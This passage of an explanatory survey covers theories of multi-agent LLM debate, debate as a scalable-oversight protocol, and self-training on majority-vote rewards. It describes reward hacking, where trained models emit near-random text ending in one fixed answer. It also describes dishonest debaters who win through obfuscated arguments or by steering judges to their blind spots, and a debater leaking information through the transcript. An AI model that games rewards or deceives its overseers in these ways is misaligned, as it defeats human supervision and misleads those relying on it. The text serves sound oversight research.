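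A rational reasoner's beliefs also form a martingale, but the average is taken from the reasoner's own point of view, before the answer is known. Choi and colleagues take the average with the right answer fixed. Suppose a rational reasoner gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and then consults a source that is right 80% of the time. If the answer is right, the reasoner's belief in it rises to 0.74 on average. If it is wrong, belief in the true alternative rises from 0.4 to 0.61 on average. The reasoner doesn't know which case holds and so expects no change on average, but the evidence tends to move the belief toward the truth in both cases. In the counting model, the average belief doesn't move toward the truth in either case, because the other agents have no information that the first one lacks.

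The agents treat one another's answers as evidence, even though none of them has looked anything up. The agents' counts double in the first round, and a belief with more counts is harder to change later.

### The symmetry condition

The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included. This condition holds for identical agents who all read one another and for agents who read only their own earlier answers.

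An agent's expected next belief can differ from its current one if identical agents read only some of the others. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, three agents stand in a line, and each reads its own answer and those of its immediate neighbours. All of them start with counts of 1 and 1, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After the round, their beliefs in the correct answer, starting from that end, are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is above the three agents' average of 0.383, so its expected next belief falls to 0.394. In another example, four agents form a ring and only one answers correctly. The agent opposite it drops to 0.2 while the others are at 0.4, so its belief is expected to rise to 0.25 in the next round. In both examples, the agent's expected belief moves toward the average of the agents it reads, which can be closer to the truth or further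 from it.

Agents with different knowledge also violate the condition. Suppose five agents hold ten counts each. One has read the relevant document and assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the other four assign it 0.5. After one round in which everyone reads everyone, the four rise to 0.527 on average and the informed agent falls to 0.793. The group's average stays at 0.58. Choi and colleagues extend their theorem to mixed groups by tracking this pooled belief, which stays exactly constant on average when all agents hold the same number of counts. Discussion can spread what one agent knows, but in this model the informed agent's belief in the right answer falls by as much as the other agents' beliefs rise in total.

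Real debates can depart from the counting model. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), three copies of one language model discussed multiple-choice questions. Debate corrected a wrong initial majority 804 times and overturned a right one 251 times. The copies exchanged reasons as well as answers, and the counting model leaves out reasons.

### Adding a drift toward the truth

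The average belief can rise only if something favours right answers over wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried the most direct method, freezing any agent as soon as it answers correctly so that only wrong answers can change. This needs the answer key, so it only indicates how much a better debate could achieve. They also tried two substitutes that need no key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both push the group toward its initial majority, so they have the same weakness as the majority-vote reward.

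Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach a more optimistic result by including the content of the responses in their model. Each agent's answer depends on a "latent concept", its underlying understanding of the question. In one of their examples, agents are asked who won the 2021 Formula 1 drivers' championship. An agent with the right concept answers Max Verstappen, while one whose concept refers to the previous season answers Lewis Hamilton. When an agent reads the others' responses, it updates its belief in each concept using the product of the responses' likelihoods under that concept.

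Hu and colleagues prove that if at least one response fits the true concept better than any other concept, the agents' expected accuracy in the next round is higher than if no response does. The theorem compares two possible debates, not accuracy before and after a debate. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between the two seasons, and each response is four times as likely under the concept it fits as under the other. After reading one "Verstappen" and four "Hamilton", the agent gives the right concept odds of 4 to 256, so its probability falls from 50% to 1.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, because five "Hamilton" responses would have lowered the probability to 0.1%.

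The minority answer can win if the response supporting it is much stronger evidence than the others. Suppose the agent who says Verstappen also describes the last lap of the season in detail, and that description is 1,000 times as likely under the right concept as under the wrong one. The odds then become 1,000 to 256 in favor of Verstappen, a probability of about 80%. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether correct reasoning persuades models more strongly than incorrect reasoning. It might when the reasoning is a proof that anyone can check, but it probably wouldn't when an agent only asserts an obscure fact.

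Hu and colleagues also state that debate beats an immediate majority vote, provided at least one initial response fits the true concept. This seems to need a further condition. For example, suppose the true concept leads to the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong concept 20% of the time, and consider only debates that start with at least one right answer. If five agents each give the true concept a probability of 60%, an immediate vote is right 62% of the time, and a vote after one round 63%. If they each give it 40%, which the listed assumptions allow, an immediate vote is right 41% of the time and a vote after one round 40%, so debate again amplifies the initial leaning.

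Another assumption is that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. This fails when models share errors or when agents have just read the same messages. An agent that reads the same mistake five times should count it once, as a factor of 4, but the formula counts it five times, as a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) concludes from the same kind of model that correlated answers can entrench shared misconceptions.

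Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile the two theories by treating debate as neutral when the agents are symmetric and corrective when one of them has a good argument that the others lack. In their system, a leader answers alone, then consults other agents one at a time if the probabilities of its own words suggest that it is unsure. This breaks the symmetry condition, so the proof that debate is neutral no longer applies, but that doesn't prove that debate improves accuracy. To prove a gain, they assume that a correct response from a peer makes the leader more accurate, and that consulting a peer with no correct response does no harm on average. The second assumption excludes the case in which a confident but mistaken peer talks the leader out of a right answer.

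### Confidence and critique

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the counting model but lets agents weight each answer by its confidence score, from 0 to 10. If right answers come with higher confidence on average, the expected belief in the right answer rises each round. This makes the belief a submartingale, a process that can only stay level or rise in expectation.

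In the example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose each right answer adds 0.8 of a count and each wrong one adds 0.5. The expected belief then rises from 0.6 to 0.64 in one round. If wrong answers are the confident ones and the weights are reversed, it falls to 0.56. The direction depends on how confident right answers are compared with wrong answers to the same question. A model can look well calibrated overall because it is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones, even if the copies that repeat a popular myth are more confident than the copies that reject it. Zhu and colleagues train their agents to state their confidence more accurately and to use one another's stated confidence, with rewards that depend on whether answers are correct. The drift toward the truth therefore comes from an answer key used earlier in training, and they acknowledge that the drift could weaken wherever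 the calibration fails.

They also change how the debate starts, drawing ten candidate answers and choosing the five that differ most from one another. This makes it more likely that at least one debater starts with the right answer, but it discards information about how common each answer was. If seven of the ten candidates are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selected five contain all three wrong answers and only two right ones. The proof that diversity helps assumes that success never becomes less likely as the number of distinct answers grows, which is much of what needs to be proved.

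The counting model also leaves out an agent's own assessment of what it has read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds this assessment as a "private critique", which contributes extra counts. The expected belief rises if the critique gives the right answer a larger share of its counts than the agent's current belief does. Suppose the current belief is 0.6 and the critique adds two counts, with 1.6 of them (80%) on the right answer. After one round with five agents, the expected belief is (3 + 1.6 + 3)/12, or 0.633. If the critique put only 0.8 of its two counts (40%) on the right answer, the expected belief would fall to 0.567.

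Each round of debate raises the belief by less than the one before. With the same advantage of 0.4 counts in every round, the belief rises by 3.3 percentage points in the first round, 2.1 in the second and 1.5 in the third, and reaches about 0.73 after ten rounds. Liu and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Meanwhile, the agents become more alike, which makes the final vote less useful. If N agents' answers have a correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 voters, and adding more agents can never raise this above two. *SLMJury* (2026) uses the same factor to explain why its best jury of three models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than its best single judge. The two effects together could explain why debates often improve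 for a round or two and then get worse. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose training the critique on problems with known answers, so the drift again depends on an answer key.

### Why refuting a lie might be easier

Judged debate is meant to work even if telling the truth is neither debater's goal. Irving and colleagues' formal argument for it uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to describe how much a judge can verify with the help of two opponents. By convention, a computation counts as feasible if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

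A judge working alone can answer only questions that it can feasibly solve, meaning in polynomial time. These questions form a class called P. If an expert supplies answers with proofs that the judge can check, the judge can handle a larger class called NP. A sudoku, for example, may take long to solve, but a finished grid is quick to check. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate of polynomial length, with optimal play on both sides, lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would take exponentially long.

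One of their examples is counting the primes below some number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 80,000. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 such steps, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice has to defend every part of her false total, so Bob can win by finding one part that is wrong. If she had told the truth at the start, he would have had no winning reply.

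Optimal play is a strong assumption, because Bob has to know which half contains the error. A computer can count the primes when the numbers go up to a million, but nobody can count them in either half when the numbers have a hundred digits, so there the theorem describes only hypothetical debaters who could. The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the final step. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an attempt to model such debates formally, points out that few problems come in the form of a two-player game.

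### Errors that nobody can locate

The assumption about optimal play turned out to matter in practice. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, such as one that let debaters use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later, but they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often make a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows that the conclusion is false.

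Prime numbers again provide an example. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it, but the number is actually the product of two large primes. She splits the range into a million parts and claims that each part contains no divisor. Exactly one of these million claims is false, but no known method could find it in a reasonable time. Bob can tell that Alice is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. But if he has to point to the false claim, he has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. If he picks any other, the debate ends with the judge confirming that Alice was right.

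The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument of this form. If the number really were prime, an honest Alice could make the same million claims, and all of them would be true. The quick test can settle this question, but there may be no equivalent test for a question such as whether a complicated design is safe.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, covers the case where the honest debater can do the whole task. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 customer complaints describe a safety fault. A person could judge any one complaint but doesn't have time to judge them all.

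1. Alice gives a verdict on every complaint, along with the total.
2. Bob, who has also gone through the complaints, points to one verdict that he disputes.
3. The person reads that complaint and decides who is right.

If Alice's total is false, at least one verdict or the addition must be wrong, and Bob can find the mistake with no more work than the task itself requires. The procedure is "doubly efficient" because the judge does little work and the honest debater does a manageable amount. Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her answer, and Bob's is the probability that the judge rejects it. The three researchers prove that the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even if it does no more work than the task requires and whatever strategy the opponent uses.

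This rules out obfuscation only if the honest debater can carry out and check every step of the task. Bob can read 10,000 complaints, but he can't search a million ranges of enormous numbers.

### Prover and estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses that harder case. The main change is that Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one.

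1. Alice, the prover, splits the question into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.
4. The process repeats, with rewards in every round, until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob gives each of the million parts a one-in-a-million chance of containing a divisor. His estimates imply that, on average, one of Alice's claims is false. Her argument works only if all of them are true, so it no longer supports her conclusion. To beat Bob, Alice would have to show that one of his estimates is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the divisor is either. Bob's estimates only have to be close enough to the truth that nobody with Alice's computing power can tell the difference, a property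 called computational indistinguishability.

Alice could try to obfuscate again in the next round, when the debate turns to one of her smaller claims. In the proof, if a round has q claims, the resulting error in Bob's probability for that claim is at most 1/q². With 1,000 claims, each estimate would be off by no more than one in a million, and the errors would add up to no more than one in a thousand.

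Under this protocol, an honest prover's argument can fail. Suppose the 600-digit number is prime, and Alice truthfully claims that none of the million parts contains a divisor. Bob can't distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so he may give the same estimates. Alice can't show that he is wrong, so this argument fails even though its conclusion is true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition. Roughly, the right answer must have a supporting argument whose conclusion still holds when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. A claim that most of 1,000 complaints describe a safety fault is stable if the true share is 70%, because an error of one percentage point in every estimate would lower the estimated share only to 69%. A million-step proof is not stable if every step has to be correct. Under this condition, an honest debater can win with about as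 much computation as a dishonest opponent has.

The protocol keeps the dishonest prover from winning through obfuscation, but it may also keep true claims from winning if the only arguments for them are fragile. The mathematics cannot establish whether most important questions have stable arguments. Long chains of reasoning are common in mathematics and engineering, and someone would have to find versions of them that tolerate small errors.

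Even if honesty is the best strategy, training might not produce honest debaters. Elasky and colleagues note that an existing safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for debate also depends on assumptions about whether training converges and whether the models explore enough strategies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the guarantees cover only the verdict, so a debater could argue honestly and still use the transcript to pass on information it should not disclose.

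### How many judgments a person has to make

A debate that ends in the right verdict may still be impractical if it takes too much of a human judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and four others, measures this demand as the number of bits of the transcript that a judge has to read to decide correctly. The paper calls this number debate query complexity and finds that it can be very low, partly by having debaters argue about a circuit, a computation made up of simple yes-or-no steps.

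Suppose the circuit has a million steps, each combining two earlier results into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. Naming one step out of a million takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, then the step's two inputs and its output, for a total of 23 bits. A circuit a thousand times larger would add only ten bits. The researchers also show that proving some functions need more reading than this would solve hard problems about the minimum size of circuits, so the limits may be hard to find.

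*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts human judgments rather than bits of the transcript, since a single bit can stand for a difficult question. It represents the human judge as an oracle, a function that returns 0 or 1 for any question, and looks for protocols that query the oracle as few times as possible for the particular problem being debated.

The oracle can't be mistaken in this framework, because the correct answer depends on whatever the oracle returns. If people consistently misjudge some kind of question, an ideal debate reproduces the misjudgment. Asking for fewer judgments also makes each one more important. In the circuit example, the verdict depends on one step out of a million, so a mistake about that step decides the debate.

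### Judges with predictable errors

A majority vote over several attempts corrects a judge's occasional random mistakes. But it doesn't help if the judge is always wrong about the same 1% of claims, and a debater can steer the debate toward those claims.

Suppose the judge of the debate about primes believes that 91 is prime. Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. Each time she splits the range, she puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly objects to that half every time, which leads the debate to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. The judge would reach the wrong verdict even if they were right about every other number below a million. Bob could point out that 7 × 13 = 91, but in a dispute about values or expert opinion, there may be no such demonstration. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026)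 remarks that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this problem judge hacking. Carro and colleagues, who tested some of its consequences, summarise the argument that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The jury's diversity matters more than its size. Suppose three judges each have blind spots covering 1% of claims. If no two judges share a blind spot, the majority is always right. But if two of them share a blind spot on even one claim in 10,000, a debater who can steer the debate to that claim wins every time. A jury's average accuracy on randomly chosen claims is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against a skilled debater. Its performance in a debate depends on whether the debater can reach a claim that most of the jury gets wrong, and copies of one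 model are likely to be wrong about the same claims.

A different response is to rely less on the judge. In standard debate, the two sides still disagree at the end, so a judge who can barely follow the arguments does little better than guessing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a procedure in which the debaters can agree, and proves that it beats standard debate if the judge is weak enough and the debaters are well calibrated. The proof's condition includes the factor 1 − 8β, where β measures the debaters' miscalibration. Even if all other errors were zero, β would have to be below about 6% for the procedure to beat a judge who guesses. The procedure therefore requires trusting the debaters instead of the judge, which is hard to justify if the aim is to supervise models that might be dishonest.

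### Where new information comes from

The theories differ most on how a belief can become more accurate than what the participants already thought. For example, the participants might disagree about whether a company paid an invoice, with a bank statement as the only evidence.

If none of the agents has seen the statement, the counting model predicts that discussion will move their beliefs at random. Better arguments can't replace the missing document, though in a model where agents judge one another's reasoning, discussion could still help them notice a contradiction in what they do know. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about fact-checking by identical agents, which are all limited by the same evidence.

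Theories of multi-agent debate predict different outcomes when one agent has seen the statement. In the counting model, that agent's answer is one vote among five. Hu and colleagues' agents can give the answer much more weight if it quotes details that only someone with the statement would know. Zhu and colleagues' agents give it more weight if the informed agent is more confident than those that are guessing. In Liu and colleagues' model, the other agents have to recognise that the quotation settles the question. Agents can learn both confidence and critique from labelled examples, and the hope is that these carry over to questions without labels.

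In judged debate, both debaters may know the answer from the start, and the judge is the one who learns. The debater with the true answer points the judge to the line on the bank statement that shows the payment. This can work even if the other debater lies, but it needs an honest debater who can find the line and a judge who can read it correctly. Both conditions are easy to meet with a bank statement, but in a million-step argument about a new design, the honest debater may not be able to find the decisive line, and the judge may misread it.

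## Self-training experiments on questions with known answers

The theory of majority-vote training doesn't establish how often a real model's most common answer is correct, or what happens when one network learns from thousands of questions at once. Researchers test this by training models on maths and science questions and using the known answers only for scoring. Many also repeat the training with the known answers as the reward, to measure how much accuracy the models lose by training without them.

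The results depend on which measure of accuracy a study reports. Single-sample accuracy is the share of individual answers that are right. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the most frequent of many answers is right. In the earlier example of a model that favoured the right answer on 70% of questions, sharpening raised only single-sample accuracy. A rise in majority accuracy means that the model favours the right answer on more questions than before.

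### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions of one benchmark at a time, without the answers. The single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 (30 harder problems). Majority accuracy on MATH-500, with 64 samples per question, rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that sharpening each question separately could not have produced the increase in majority accuracy. A model trained on one benchmark also did better on the others.

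Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller model on each. Before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those in the middle. Training cut its average response to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 624. The experiment cut off every response at 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have reached the limit before giving an answer it could have found. But models that already had extensive training in reasoning improved too. For example, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, or about five more problems out of 30.

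The gains were smaller where the model knew less. On the hardest level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, compared with 45 on the easiest. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, the change in accuracy for six models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. The multiple-choice format may have contributed to this, because with only a few wrong options, wrong answers are more likely to agree with each other than in a maths problem, where they can be spread over many numbers.

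Zuo and colleagues argue that bad labels do so little harm largely because the model's wrong answers are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten samples give 7 twice, 12 once, and seven other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 7, so the two 7s wrongly earn a reward and the 12 wrongly earns none. The other seven samples correctly earn none, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

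This can't be the whole explanation, because training on that question still pushes the model toward 7. A model that never found a correct answer could also get mostly correct rewards if its wrong answers varied enough. If the model gets better at such a question, the improvement must come from training on other questions.

### Collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same reward on larger collections of problems and tested the model on competition problems outside them. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 older AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well at its peak as it did when trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the model at first improved as fast as it did with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then got much worse. Its peak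 was 75% of the final performance of true-answer training, which kept improving. The model trained on the MATH collection also collapsed when training continued beyond two passes through the data.

The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This is reward hacking, in which training raises a reward by exploiting its flaws rather than by improving the model at the task. The reward is based on agreement among the model's answers to the same question, so a model can earn a high reward by giving one answer to every question.

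*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a Qwen2.5-3B model in this state, which had trained on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. The other asked for the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0. All the samples agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward.

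Measured by how often it gave each answer, the model was certain of 0, even though its own reasoning supported the right answer. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, and in these two cases training had made that answer wrong without removing the knowledge needed to get it right. Someone who judged the model's beliefs only by its final answers would have wrongly concluded that it did not know the chemistry.

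Rahman and colleagues also found that success depended strongly on the model. Under majority-vote rewards, only their maths-specialised Qwen model made lasting gains, in both maths and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps, and a Llama model got worse at maths while its self-assigned reward rose.

Before self-training a Llama model, they tried to repair it by training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 problems with long worked solutions. Majority-vote training then improved its accuracy on new problems, but it did not when they used the same problems without the reasoning. They had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so they had already used an answer key before self-training, much as Zhu and colleagues did when they trained debaters to state their confidence accurately.

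### Five rewards and one pattern

He and colleagues tested whether a different reward or better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards that the model can compute without an answer key.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How performance declined |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent answer | Gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-word predictions far from a uniform guess | Gradually |
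| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the words chosen | Text became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Text became repetitive |

The probability reward favours short responses because it multiplies the probabilities of all the words. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word response has a joint probability of 0.35, and a hundred-word response has a joint probability of about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards use averages, so they don't favour short responses in this way, but a model can raise them by repeating predictable phrases.

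Early in training, using majority-vote answers as the training signal worked as well as or better than using true answers on three benchmarks. The researchers then varied the randomness of sampling, the number of questions per update, the number of samples per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, it collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

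He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their own comparison of models makes this less certain. In the reported run, reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with earlier training on reasoning, but fell to nearly zero by step 200 for the corresponding base model. The more stable model might also have collapsed in a longer run, but the experiment doesn't show that.

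He and colleagues propose testing a model by how long it takes to collapse. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on true answers. With settings chosen to speed up the failure, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test took less than a fifth of the computation of full training. The researchers say the test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are right, which can't be checked without one. A developer without a key would have to rely on some other sign, such as the jump in self-assigned reward that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

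To see what happens to individual beliefs, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with the trajectory-level entropy reward. They tracked the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next word. On 22 problems, training only made the model more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the two problems where the answer improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even while the default answer was wrong. This can happen because picking the most probable word at every step doesn't always produce the most probable response overall.

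Training on one problem also changed the answers to others. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Each time, the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were already close to changing. A test on problems that the model originally got right would have shown whether such training also makes right answers wrong.

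A related experiment used 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was nearly always wrong, with over 40% of the samples agreeing on the wrong answer. After 100 steps, every training label was wrong. Accuracy on two separate competition benchmarks still improved, so the gains can't have come from rewarding correct answers. The model may have learned to present its answers properly, or become more decisive on other problems where it leaned toward the right answer. A comparison with random rewards would help separate these explanations, particularly since Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can benefit from rewards unrelated to correctness.

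### Ways to delay the collapse

In experiments by He and colleagues, training stayed stable with up to 128 questions and failed with 512 or more. Ding's theory is meant to explain this pattern. Every run had 600 steps of 32 questions each, so a run with 32 training questions used each one 600 times, while a run with 512 used each about 38 times. He and colleagues confirmed the pattern for the three smallest sets with three random seeds.

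Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was about twice as large after training on 512 questions as after training on 32. Shafayat and colleagues add that a small set soon stops providing a training signal, because once all samples for a question agree, they earn the same reward and the algorithm can't favor one response over another. On AIME 2024, their model settled on a single response to nearly every question, yet its accuracy stayed high.

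This makes self-training safer as a last adjustment for a small set of questions that a user wants answered. It doesn't make those answers more reliable, because self-training can still turn a wrong majority answer into a unanimous one.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to keep training on a larger set:

- They stopped early, using true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems to find the peak. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough.
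- They took all the labels from the original model, before any training. This kept the run stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the labels.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Performance kept improving over three passes and came close to that of training on true answers for all the problems.

Stopping early needs some true answers, but the other two methods can work without any. One picked out the easy problems by how often the model's own answers agreed, which assumes that agreement shows a problem is easy and not that the answers share a mistake. The other used labels from the original model, which prevents one feedback loop. If the model drifts toward answering 0 to everything, its votes also drift and start to reward 0, whereas labels fixed in advance still penalise it. However, these labels also preserve the original model's mistakes.

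*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that labels an answer correct only if agreement on it is strong enough. The method also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. This should reduce the damage from nearly tied votes, but it offers less protection against confident errors, such as the wrong answers that received more than 40% of the votes in He and colleagues' set of 32 problems.

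### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues explain the early gains by how training combines questions in batches. For each question, the training algorithm computes a small change to the model's parameters that would make the rewarded answers more likely. It then applies the sum of these changes across the batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and wrong labels do serious damage only if many of them push the model in the same direction.

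They write the total update under majority voting as

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E,

where G_true is the update that true labels would have produced from the same responses, and E is at right angles to it. The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the true update that goes missing. The length of E relative to G_true is the misdirection, R. Shrinkage only makes the model learn more slowly, but misdirection makes it learn something else. After 20 steps of one run, shrinkage was 0.02 and misdirection 0.24, so the update contained 98% of the true one and pointed 14 degrees away from it.

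Misdirection depends on how the errors add up. If 100 errors of equal size point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about 10 times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, it is 100 times as long. When wrong and true contributions have the same typical size, the formula is

R² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g],

where B is the number of questions, ε is the share with wrong labels, and ρ_e and ρ_g are the average alignments between errors and between true contributions. In the first batch of their main run, ρ_g was about 0.022 on questions with a right majority, and the errors were hardly more aligned than under a random reward.

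With those values and 30% wrong labels, the misdirection in a batch of 256 questions is about 0.21, and a batch 100 times larger would reduce it to 0.02. If the errors were as aligned as the true contributions, the misdirection would be 0.35 with 256 questions and would not fall below 0.30 however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues compared true-label updates with majority-vote updates on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the cosine of the angle between updates, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Even two true-label updates align only partly if they come from different questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine was 0.842 between two such updates, 0.831 between two majority-vote updates and 0.834 between one of each kind. Dividing 0.834 by √(0.842 × 0.831) corrects for the limited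 number of questions and gives 0.997. On all five models, the corrected cosine was 1 within the margin of error.

These comparisons leave out questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because training on true labels would not change the model on those questions. When the samples are all wrong but differ, a vote can still push the model toward one of the wrong answers. Including these questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine at about 0.99 but raised misdirection within the batch from 0.43 to 0.75. A single update based on votes can therefore change the model considerably in ways that training on true labels would not.

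The most direct test of the theory introduced errors on purpose. In one version, the researchers flipped a share of the correct rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule, taking rewards away from the longest right responses and giving them to the shortest wrong ones.

| Source of the errors | Rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
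| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

(Values above 1 are due to sampling error.) In theory, flipping a share ε of the rewards at random leaves 1 − 2ε of the expected update, so 30% random flips make learning 60% slower but don't change its direction. The length rule made about as many errors on the same responses, but it turned the update slightly away from the truth. This is strong evidence that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, at least for one update.

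An experiment by Rahman and colleagues partly supports this. They replaced the true label on some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models' performance already suffered at 50%. Errors also cancelled at the start of training in the Llama models that Wilson and colleagues measured, so cancellation at the start is not enough to make a whole run robust. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama fitted wrong labels nearly as quickly as right ones, which suggests it was memorising them.

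### Why true labels still win

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with majority-vote labels and once with true labels. After 20 steps, single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with voting and 26.2 points with true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels but only to 77.2% with voting, so most of the single-sample gain from voting was sharpening, in which the model more often gives the answer it already favored.

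Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems. By step 20, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples alone. It went from right to wrong on only 3 of the other 68. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from what it learned on others. Zuo and colleagues reported a much larger rise in majority accuracy on the same benchmark, but they used a different model and trained it on the test questions.

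It is unclear why true labels end up ahead when votes give such similar updates. If random error within each step were the cause, larger batches would help, but doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap. Small errors may instead build up over time. Errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true updates. The errors therefore share a direction only weakly, but more than chance would produce.

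The run with majority voting also showed an early sign of overconfidence. The gap between the self-assigned reward and actual accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while with true labels it stayed at 9 or 10. When the majority answer was wrong, the model trained on votes gave that answer more and more consistently, even while its overall accuracy was still rising.

### Twenty steps and a thousand

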